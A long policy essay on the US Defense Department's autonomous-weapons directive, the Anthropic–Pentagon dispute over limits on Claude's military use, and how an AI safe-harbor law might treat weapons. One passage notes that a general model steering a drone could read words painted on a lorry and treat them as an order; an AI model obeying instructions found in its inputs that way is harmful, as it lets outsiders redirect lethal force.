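A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer the weapon, provided a person selects the target. The operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks, made much the same distinction.

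The directive also counts homing missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous. The crew must follow procedures that make it likely that the missile's sensor will detect only the intended targets when it switches on. If a fishing boat has drifted into the sensor's view by then, the missile may hit it, although nobody selected it as a target. Classifying the missile by what its users intend keeps many existing weapons out of the stricter category.

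### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both kinds of weapon must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The crew of a ship's gun may exercise all their judgement when they switch it on, while a drone pilot exercises it on every target, and both can meet the standard. One rule can therefore cover very different weapons, but an outsider cannot tell when a weapon falls short.

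The standard is mainly a design rule, requiring that a weapon allow human judgement. A separate rule requires the people who use the weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Neither rule requires a person to approve each attack. A Defense Department official nevertheless told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". People usually take that phrase to mean that somebody approves every strike, which an autonomous weapon does not require. The official may have meant only that a person activates the weapon and is responsible for the result.

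### Testing

The testing duties apply to every weapon the directive covers, whether or not senior officials review it. Engineers must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Its controls must show clearly what the weapon will do and what the crew have to do. Clear controls would have been useful in 2003, when, by John Hawley's account, an officer who meant only to prepare Patriot launchers caused one to fire.

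After initial operational testing, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct faults found in use.

The directive sets no permissible error rate. It calls for an "acceptable" risk of unintended attacks while the weapon still does its job, with the qualification that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. This is reasonable, since a missile defence could reach the lowest risk by never firing, and would then protect nobody. But the directive lets the officials who want the weapon decide how many mistakes to accept.

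Some of these duties go further than the text the United States accepted in Geneva in September 2026. The department requires technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but US diplomats helped to remove similar safeguards from the UN text. These positions are compatible if the government wants its own engineers to explain a weapon but does not want other governments to be able to demand the explanation.

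### The senior review

An autonomous weapon outside four exempt categories needs approval before formal development begins and again before the forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

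In the first review, the officials check from designs and plans that the weapon allows appropriate judgement, keeps to the intended time and area, and takes account of the risk to people and things that are not targets. In the second, they check that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, that training has shown that crews can use it lawfully, and that lawyers have finished their own review.

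Approval covers only the weapon that the officials examined. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, or if the enemy's likely countermeasures do, the weapon must go through both reviews again. For example, the army could not send a drone approved for hunting tanks in a desert after lorries in a town without asking the officials again.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The general testing duties still apply after a waiver, but testers are likely to be short of time when the need is urgent.

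### Four exemptions and their reasons

The directive does not explain its exemptions, though most of the reasons are easy to infer. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because a person has already made the choice that the review is meant to examine. The exemption covers only weapons with no intended autonomous mode. A drone with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review, even if its crews expect to use the autonomous mode rarely.

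Supervised weapons for local defence are exempt if they protect a crewed vehicle or ship, or a base with people in it, against attacks too fast or too numerous for ordinary control. They may select only "materiel", meaning equipment. They are exempt because a crew that had to approve every shot could respond too slowly and lose the ship. Armed forces had also used such weapons for decades before the directive, so they were more familiar to officials than most autonomous weapons.

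However, equipment can have people in it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption, although Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption also covers networked defences whose weapons are far from the base they protect, so "local" refers to the place being defended, not the weapon's location.

The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed ships by firing at equipment. An uncrewed boat has nobody on board to fight off an attacker, and a navy that could not protect such boats would have little use for them. But this exemption is looser than the one for crewed ships because the attack need not be time-critical or overwhelming. A weapon that fired at a slow boat with people aboard might qualify, even though it would be protecting only a machine. The case for letting a crewed ship's gun fire by itself rests on the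 danger to the crew and the few seconds they have to respond, and this exemption requires neither.

The remaining exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that finds and blinds enemy radars. If it picks the wrong radar, the operator can usually switch the jammer off and undo most of the harm.

| Weapon | Treatment under the directive | Why |
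|---|---|---|
| Drone that stays locked on a truck its pilot chose | No senior review | A person selected the target |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles while the crew watch | No senior review | Supervised local defence against objects |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | Senior review | Software selects, and the drone is attacking |
| Drone that searches an area for people | Senior review | Software selects, and the targets are people |
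| Tower gun that fires at anyone approaching a border | Senior review | The targets are people |
| Anti-personnel mine | Outside the directive | Excluded by name |

None of these results depends on a weapon's generality or intelligence. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, what the target is and what the weapon is for, which ranks them more sensibly than Aguirre's tiers do. The tiers can put the missile gun and the person-seeking drone on the same level, or even place stricter limits on the gun. Under the directive, the department reviews the drone at its highest level and handles the gun through ordinary procedures.

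Those procedures, though, are the same for a drone that targets people as for one that targets tanks. Three of the exemptions do not cover weapons that target people, but approval is otherwise no harder to get.

### What the directive does not prohibit

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive in 2023, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". If officials approve, the US military can have an autonomous drone that targets people, one that nobody can call back, or one with both features. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people outright.

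The directive is also a policy, not a statute, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. It binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA. It also does not cover cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern those and the department saw no need to include them.

It is hard to tell how demanding the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by Congress's research service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review in the seven years since it took effect. The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Developers may have designed their weapons to fit an exemption, in which case the review has affected weapon design without being used. Or officials may have reviewed weapons in secret. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether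 the directive achieves its aims, though Human Rights Watch considers it an inadequate response to the dangers in any case.

### The overdue revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump on 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told the department to review it every year after that. The department had published no new version by late September and appears not to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

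The memorandum contains few details about the update. It calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which fits the existing testing requirements. It also calls for fewer barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean more exemptions or a quicker review. It does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and an update could keep, define or drop it.

Part of the debate is about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them rather than replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the larger change of treating the "kill chain", the software that connects finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

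The proposal would address a gap in the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A headquarters program that picks targets may fall outside the directive if only the drones it sends orders to count as weapons. But the same program may also handle supplies and weather reports. If reviewers include everything that feeds into a strike, they will have to examine many of the army's computer systems, a problem Aurel Sari also sees in the UN definition.

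Congress may settle some of this by statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and define what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, a requirement close to the traceability that negotiators cut from the UN text. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but otherwise urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

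The same bill relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check the weapons. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the revision is overdue, the department is preparing to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each of the armed services would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

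The Pentagon plans to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the department is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

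Despite its name, the command could build drones that are not autonomous in the directive's sense. Its approved mission is to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" on a large scale, which can include remotely piloted drones. But a command that buys drones by the thousand and has to get them past enemy jamming will face the same pressure to automate targeting as the armies in Ukraine. If the annual revisions also loosen the review process, officials may see fewer of the weapons that most need review.

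### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic's Claude is a general-purpose language model that can write, program and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks without constant direction. The Defense Department began using it in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

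The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the facts both sides accept. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The department accepted those terms for a while, giving the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

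In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work as a possible source of spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

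Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument on weapons was about reliability. Language models can produce answers their developers did not want, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote in the public statement that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

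Unlike the argument from dignity, this objection weakens as the models improve. Tests like those in the directive could in principle resolve it, if the two sides agreed on how many errors were too many. The restriction also allowed Claude to help people choose targets, as long as people made the decision.

The objection to surveillance, by contrast, applied even if the model worked. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company was now judging policy as well as its product, which made it easier for the department to argue that Anthropic wanted a say in government decisions.

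### The department's reasons

The department held that the government decides which lawful uses to make of a tool it has bought. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

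Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A commander also needs to know that a system will work during an operation, whatever its supplier thinks of the war. If every component came with its own list of forbidden uses, military planners would need legal advice on each supplier's restrictions.

Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A restriction both sides know before they sign is much less of a veto than a right to withdraw support during a battle. It is more like an aircraft maker stating how much weight a wing can carry, but this holds only while the restriction reflects what the product can do. If Claude became reliable enough to run a weapon and Anthropic still refused, the company would be making a moral choice on the army's behalf.

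The department also argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because law and military policy already dealt with both uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. For autonomous weapons this argument is weak. The directive permits them after a review, so "all lawful uses" includes them. The government can also change the directive by itself, and three months after the dispute broke out Trump ordered the department to rewrite it. If the restriction had been redundant, the department would have conceded only the principle by accepting it.

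### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes, and it won in one and lost in the other.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had penalized it without first giving it a hearing. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. Anthropic had no access to the model once the department had installed it, and the government's remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. Lin also doubted the government's fear of sabotage, since Hegseth had just threatened to declare the company essential to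 national security. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The concession in California does not fully address this fear, because a company without access to an installed model could still train the next version to refuse certain tasks. But any developer could do the same, including those that accept "all lawful uses".

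The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

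Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither is likely to settle whether a language model is fit to run a weapon.

### A general model with a narrow job

An arms maker could use a model like Claude in a weapon without retraining it. Software on a drone could have the model check each camera image for a tank, then pass the answer to the autopilot. The drone would only hunt tanks, although the model could also draft a contract or debug a program.

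Whether this drone is narrow depends on whether a regulator examines the drone or its model. The drone has one task, which points to Aguirre's tier 2 if it does that task at an expert's level. If the regulator counts the thousands of tasks the model can do, the drone belongs in tier 3. "Narrow" then describes how someone has set up the system, which an engineer can change by typing a new instruction.

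A general model given only one task may still do things a simple image classifier can't, such as reading the words painted on a lorry's roof and treating them as an order. The classifier can only sort images into the categories its developers gave it. The case for lenience towards narrow AI assumes that a limited task limits the ways a system can go wrong, which is less true of a general model.

Large models also need more computing power than a small drone can carry, so they are more likely to run at a headquarters, where they can read reports and images and propose targets for people to approve. Fox News reported that the American military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and maintained that people made the final decisions. Under the directive, a system that only proposes targets for approval is semi-autonomous at most. If somebody connects the model's output directly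 to the drones, the combination becomes an autonomous weapon, even though the model itself is unchanged. Keeping a person to approve each target may not change much, since an officer with 300 proposals to approve in an hour has 12 seconds for each.

The directive handles this better than a rule about generality would, because it grants permission for a particular use. One of the department's principles for AI requires "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within them, so approval of a general model to find tanks would not cover finding people. But a new use may need no engineering work. Someone will notice when a contractor asks for money to build a new sensor, whereas an officer who changes a model's use by rewriting a sentence of instructions may not realise that the change needs two senior reviews.

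### How far a supplier's refusal reaches

Anthropic's restriction was only a contract term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the company could not enforce it technically or see how the department used Claude. If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon, Anthropic might not have known until the news reported it.

The restriction also did not apply to other developers' models. Hegseth had pointed out that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. An army can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or do without a general model. Russia's V2U reportedly uses a widely available image-recognition program that no supplier can withhold.

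Several developers refusing together would be harder to replace, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google did file a brief on its side in Washington, though in a personal capacity. But the government has since increased the penalty for refusing. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, which includes the principle that no company should be able to prevent the use of a system the forces depend on. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. Many people consider the rule a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations. A developer that wants defence contracts now has a strong reason to leave restrictions like Anthropic's out of its terms from the start.

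## Adopting, deferring to or overriding weapons rules in an AI safe harbor

A supplier's refusal limits an army only until it finds another supplier, so a lasting limit has to come from legislation. If a parliament gives narrow AI a safe harbor like the one Aguirre suggests, it must decide how the harbor treats weapons, because a drone that hunts people is narrow AI too. It could look to the Red Cross proposal, the text that countries agreed on under the CCW in September 2026, or the US directive, but these treat the same weapons quite differently.

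### Six weapons under four sets of rules

In the column for the three-property rule, tier 1 may require nothing, while tier 2 requires registration, audits and an approved safety case.

| Weapon | Three-property rule | Red Cross proposal | CCW text | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | No duties, because it is not AI | Ban | Probably outside the definition | Outside, excluded by name |
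| Ship-defence gun | Tier 2 if its software learned the task, otherwise no duties | Legal with limits | Legal with human control | No senior review |
| Radar-homing munition | Probably no duties, because engineers wrote its rules by hand | Legal with limits | Legal with human control, if matching a signal counts as identifying | Senior review, unless the crew aim it at a known radar |
| Drone locked on a chosen vehicle | Probably tier 1 or 2 | Outside, because a person chose the target | Outside, because a person chose the target | No senior review |
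| Drone hunting vehicles in an area | Tier 1 or 2 | Legal only if predictable, and only against vehicles that are military by nature | Legal with human control | Senior review |
| Drone hunting people | Tier 1 or 2 | Ban | Legal with human control, unless it has no lawful use | Senior review |

The disagreement over mines is mostly about scope and definitions, not how dangerous mines are. Only the Red Cross proposal treats a mine as an autonomous weapon. Aguirre's tiers cover only software that learns, the United States has a separate policy on mines, and the CCW definition requires a weapon to "identify" a target, which a pressure plate probably does not do. An AI law can safely ignore mines in the 162 states that belong to the Ottawa Convention, but no such ban applies elsewhere.

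Navies may keep the ship-defence gun under every column. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives two reasons to worry less about such older systems: they are beside their users, and they search for something simple. Neither reason affects a system's tier, and the gun may fall in tier 2.

UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns against confusing autonomy with intelligence. Aguirre distinguishes them but counts both towards the same total, so a gun that gets better at recognising missiles can move up a tier. UNIDIR also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas Aguirre's tiers require classifying a system as either autonomous or not.

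The tiers probably don't cover the radar-homing munition because it is so simple. Engineers can specify the signal it should match, so it needs no machine learning. The US directive refers it to senior officials because it selects its own target while attacking. The Red Cross would worry less about the target, since an air-defence radar is military by nature, but would limit where and for how long the munition searches.

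Under all three weapons rules, a person has made the decision that matters for the drone locked on a chosen vehicle. Aguirre's test is arguably better here because it also considers what someone could easily make the drone do, and a software update could let the drone choose lorries for itself.

The last two rows differ only in the Red Cross column. The US directive, the CCW text and the tiers all treat a drone that hunts people much like one that hunts tanks. A parliament that thinks the difference matters can't just copy "weapons law" in general, because only the Red Cross model, of the three, distinguishes between them, and it is a proposal.

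### Copying the Geneva text

A clause that adopts the September text might read:

Under one possible rule, a developer could not claim the safe harbor for an autonomous weapon whose use the CCW elements of September 2026 prohibit. For any other autonomous weapon, the developer could claim it only if the licensing body found that users can exercise the control and human judgment that the elements require. A developer who could not claim it would be liable, regardless of fault, for harm to people and property that humanitarian law protects.

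Without the last sentence, losing the harbor would have very little effect on the maker of a narrow drone, because Aguirre's strict liability applies only to systems strong in all three properties. The reference to protected people keeps an arms maker from owing damages to the enemy soldiers its weapon was meant to kill.

None of the six weapons clearly loses the harbor under this clause. The mine and the locked drone fall outside the definition. The outcome for the gun, the munition and the vehicle-hunting drone depends on a finding about control. Even the drone that hunts people may keep the harbor, because a single lawful use keeps it out of the prohibited group. If the parliament copied the Red Cross proposal instead, the people-hunting drone would lose the harbor, and the vehicle-hunting drone would keep it only if its maker limited it to targets such as tanks.

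Aguirre separates AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage, much as the two-tier approach does for weapons, and this distinction helps with choosing a version. For the prohibited kind, he wants definitions "as crisp as possible" and practical ways to verify and enforce them. "Incapable of lawful use" does not meet those criteria. A ban on target profiles that represent people comes closer, because an inspector can examine what the software is designed to detect.

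Copying the September text into law would also give it more force than its negotiators did. According to a United Nations transcript, Portugal's delegate told the group during the final week that "we are not codifying or developing new international law", and France pointed out that the text was not a treaty. A parliament can still enact the text, but it can't claim to be carrying out an international obligation by doing so.

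A parliament that wants both tiers should copy a fixed text of the elements. A clause that refers to them "as amended" lets a body in which Russia and the United States each have a veto change part of the parliament's AI law, and that body may not keep two tiers. Løvold recounts that at about 2 a.m. on the last night of the November conference, the draft mandate still described an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but the phrase was gone by 3:30.

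Adoption has advantages. If countries use one definition, developers do not have to satisfy thirty, and rivals who agree on little else have accepted this one. Adoption also fits Aguirre's scheme, in which safe harbors come first and, once proper regulation exists, complying with it can become the safe harbor. The ICRC (2026) called the draft elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations, but it was judging the text before the last cuts and wanted additions even then.

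### Judging an attack before anyone launches it

Humanitarian law applies to particular attacks, but a licensing body has to decide whether to approve a weapon before anyone has bought it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to make a similar judgment. They must determine whether a new weapon would break the law "in some or all circumstances", words that the GGE on LAWS repeated in its December 2025 draft. A state can therefore find, for example, that a weapon would be lawful over a desert but not over a suburb.

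A licensing body could attach the same kind of condition to a safe harbor, as medicines regulators do when they approve a drug for one illness. But doctors may still prescribe the drug for another illness, and an army may still send the drone over the suburb. Withdrawing the safe harbor would then punish the developer for the army's decision, while keeping it in place would leave the condition with no effect on anyone.

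The safe harbor should judge developers only on what they control. A developer can fit the drone with a timer and an off switch, restrict its target profile and test its software. It can also report how the share of civilians among the targets the drone selects varies with the population where it is used. Neither the developer nor the licensing body can assess whether a future attack would be proportionate.

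Secrecy is another obstacle. The December draft encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, but made allowances for national security and companies' proprietary information. Defence ministries that hesitate to tell each other how they review weapons will not readily share their test data with a civilian agency.

### Rules for states and rules for developers

The September text mostly covers the conduct of states in war, while a safe harbor concerns companies' liability for their products. In Aguirre's scheme, responsibility falls on those who create, provide or host a model, and the soldier who launches a drone is closer to an end user.

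Two clauses that states cut from the December draft could have closed this gap. One was addressed to designers, and the other covered making and transferring unlawful weapons. A parliament could have turned the second almost directly into an offence for companies, including its exception for the few weapons needed for training and countermeasures. Armenia told the group in September that it would also have welcomed text on transfers and the risk of weapons reaching the wrong buyer.

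Some of the draft's other measures are addressed to states, but engineers would have to carry them out. Under the draft, for example, states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and reduce bias in data sets, neither of which an army can easily do after a weapon is delivered. A parliament could make both measures conditions of the safe harbor, and they would suit a licensing body better than the law on attacks does. But the parliament would then be writing rules for developers inspired by the UN text rather than adopting it.

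The draft also required states to "prevent and suppress" violations by people under their jurisdiction. That duty could extend to a company's staff, but only where somebody had broken the law of war, so it would not apply to a badly designed drone still in a warehouse.

### Police and border guards

The late cuts that Human Rights Watch describes left the September text tied to humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. The text therefore doesn't cover a border force that mounts an automatic gun on a tower in peacetime, and the US directive doesn't either.

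Under human rights law, police officers may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and a person's membership of a group is never enough to justify it. A clause that copied the CCW text would set stricter requirements for an army's drone than for the same drone used by police, even though almost any police use of it against people would be illegal. The parliament can fix this by applying the clause to every weapon, whoever buys it, and by citing human rights law as well as humanitarian law.

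### Leaving weapons to weapons law

Deference can take two forms that look alike and have nearly opposite effects. A parliament can refuse to protect weapons:

An illustrative clause could read, "The safe harbor for narrow systems does not cover a weapon or a system designed to be part of one. All other duties under this Act continue to apply. Nothing in this Act permits a use that weapons law forbids."

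Or it can take them out of the AI law altogether:

> Illustration: This Act does not apply to AI systems that a developer supplies, or a public body uses, exclusively for military purposes. Other national law and international law continue to govern those systems.

Under the first clause, all the weapons in the table lose the safe harbor, even the ship's gun. Those that contain AI are still subject to the other requirements, so a competent people-hunting drone still needs registration, audits and a safety case. The maker's liability stays roughly the same, because the clause adds no strict liability. But the maker can no longer show a court or a customer an official finding that the drone is a safe, narrow system.

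The second clause removes those duties as well. The people-hunting drone then faces fewer requirements than it would under the three-property rule alone, and a weapon strong in all three properties is no longer subject to tier 3. The second clause may therefore be the most permissive, even though it looks neutral.

The European Union's AI Act defers to other law on military weapons. Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" by any kind of organization. According to the preamble, this is because defence policy belongs largely to the member states and public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Act still applies to ordinary police work, so it would normally cover a border tower used for policing, though a government could try to relabel the tower as national security.

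There is a good argument for leaving weapons to specialists. An agency that assesses chatbots and medical software has nobody who knows how a radar-homing munition fails. According to another United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom told a September meeting that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to this work and needed legal, military and technical expertise. Austria warned the same meeting against a "myriad of national approaches", and every country that writes weapons rules into its AI law adds another approach. An exclusion may also be necessary to pass an AI law at all, if the defence ministry would otherwise block it.

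Patience may also help. Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains in Transformer that some policymakers see the UN work as one step in a longer process. They think even non-binding guidance can influence behaviour and make later law easier to reach. Others fear that a modest result will prevent a better one.

### When deference amounts to permission

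The argument against deferring is that a weapon is legal unless some rule forbids it, so a parliament that defers to the CCW accepts only the limits that the most reluctant government will agree to. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist whom Løvold quotes, said the outcome of the November conference "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

Humanitarian law still applies during the wait, and a UN General Assembly resolution reaffirmed in December 2025 that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with it. But that principle rules out almost none of the weapons armies want to buy. In practice, deferring lets armies have drones that hunt people until at least 2028.

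The charge fits the exclusion much better than the clause that only withdraws the harbor, because a parliament that withdraws the harbor declines to vouch for the weapon but keeps its own powers. If it prefers an exclusion, it can add an end date, so that the AI law applies to weapons from 2029 unless a binding instrument exists by then. Governments that wanted to keep the exclusion would then have a reason to finish the talks.

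### Overriding with a stricter rule

A parliament that will not wait could write its own ban:

For example, a safe harbor law could ban anyone from developing, making or supplying an autonomous weapon designed to target people, even if international law or military policy would allow the weapon. The law could let the developer of any other autonomous weapon claim the safe harbor only with an approved safety case that covers the weapon's effects on civilians.

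This clause stops the drone that hunts people, and also the mine if the Act counts mines as autonomous weapons. The gun, the munition and the vehicle-hunting drone can keep the safe harbor if their makers produce evidence about civilians, which the tiers don't clearly require. The locked drone is unaffected. This clause comes closer than the others here to the distinctions most people would draw between the six weapons.

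International law permits a national ban on autonomous weapons, because no treaty obliges a state to own them. Belgium set a precedent in 1995 when it banned anti-personnel mines by statute, two years before the Ottawa Convention. Other governments can see from a national ban that the wording works and that an army can operate under it.

The ban's main weakness is that, as Aguirre writes, developers can generally get round a local prohibition by moving, which is why he puts most prohibitions at the international level. A workshop that makes foam drones can move far more easily than a chip factory. The ban does more in a country whose own army is the main customer, because the army still can't buy from a factory that has moved abroad, provided the Act binds the defence ministry.

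That army is at a disadvantage if its enemy has no such rule. Finland and its neighbours left the mine ban for this reason. A parliament can repeal its own statute faster than it can leave a treaty. A rule limited to weapons that target people at least lets the army keep its missile defences and anti-tank drones.

### Overriding with a looser rule

An override can also run the other way:

A safe harbor could, for example, override other national and international rules that restrict autonomous weapons. A developer with an approved safety case for a narrow system could then claim the safe harbor even if the system is such a weapon.

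All six weapons could keep the safe harbor under this clause, assuming the mine needs one. But if the country later joined a treaty banning drones that hunt people and its army used one, it could not cite the safe harbor to justify the breach. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Otherwise, any government could cancel its promises to other countries by passing a statute. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary law, and the same principle applies to customary duties.

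A domestic court might still have to apply the statute and dismiss a claim against the manufacturer. But the strike would remain illegal under international law, other states could demand reparation, and a foreign or international court with jurisdiction could try the commander. Additional Protocol I also makes a state that violates it liable to pay compensation where warranted. The looser clause could therefore shift part of the cost from the manufacturer to taxpayers.

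Its supporters would answer that fear of lawsuits may keep careful companies out of the market, and that a weapon that spares civilians better than artillery deserves encouragement. These are reasons to protect developers who build to a high standard, but not when their weapons break the law. A harbor conditional on legal compliance would therefore serve the same purpose without the clause's second sentence.

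### Contractors who already have a shield

Most of these clauses work by exposing developers to lawsuits, which assumes that somebody can sue them. In the United States that is often doubtful. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a father sued a helicopter manufacturer after his son, a Marine co-pilot, drowned in a crash at sea. He argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that state law cannot make a military contractor pay for a design defect if three things are true:

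- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The reasoning was that the government had chosen the design, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits back to it. People attacked with a weapon may have even less chance of winning a lawsuit. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that in wartime combat no duty of care is owed to the people against whom force is directed. Courts have since disagreed about how far that protection extends to contractors.

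Suppose strict liability would add $40 million to the valid claims against a drone maker, but immunity and distance block 95% of those claims. The expected cost is then $2 million, or $200 per drone over 10,000 drones, and the army may cover that by paying a higher price.

Learned software could weaken the Boyle defence. An army can specify that a drone must recognise 99% of tanks, but nobody specifies what the classifier should learn about delivery vans, so a court might doubt that the government approved the feature that went wrong. A licensing scheme could strengthen the defence, because an official's approval of a detailed safety case would help the maker show that the government accepted the design. Judges created the defence, so Congress could exclude it in an AI statute. A legislature that wants its clause to change how companies behave should address immunity expressly, or use a ban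 or a licence that does not depend on anyone suing.

### A tracking camera that becomes part of a weapon

Suppose a company sells a camera module that keeps a drone pointed at whatever its user marks on a screen. Film crews use it to follow cyclists, and rescue teams to follow swimmers. Then a buyer fits it to a drone with an explosive charge, marks a lorry and lets the module steer. Later, somebody adds a program that picks out and marks lorries itself. The drone is now an autonomous weapon, although the module has not changed and its maker may know nothing about it.

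The module should qualify for Aguirre's safe harbor for narrow systems, because its developer designed it only to follow a marked object. It might not qualify as passive, because that test depends on what a system could do after "modest modification".

The clause that adopts the CCW text creates the most trouble for this company. Aurel Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that the text's definition can be read broadly, and on that reading a component might count merely because it can feed into a strike. Its maker could then lose the harbor because of what a stranger did with the component. The clause that withdraws the harbor avoids this by referring to systems "designed to be part of" a weapon. The stricter override also depends on design, so the ban would apply to whoever built a people-hunting drone around the module, not to the module's maker.

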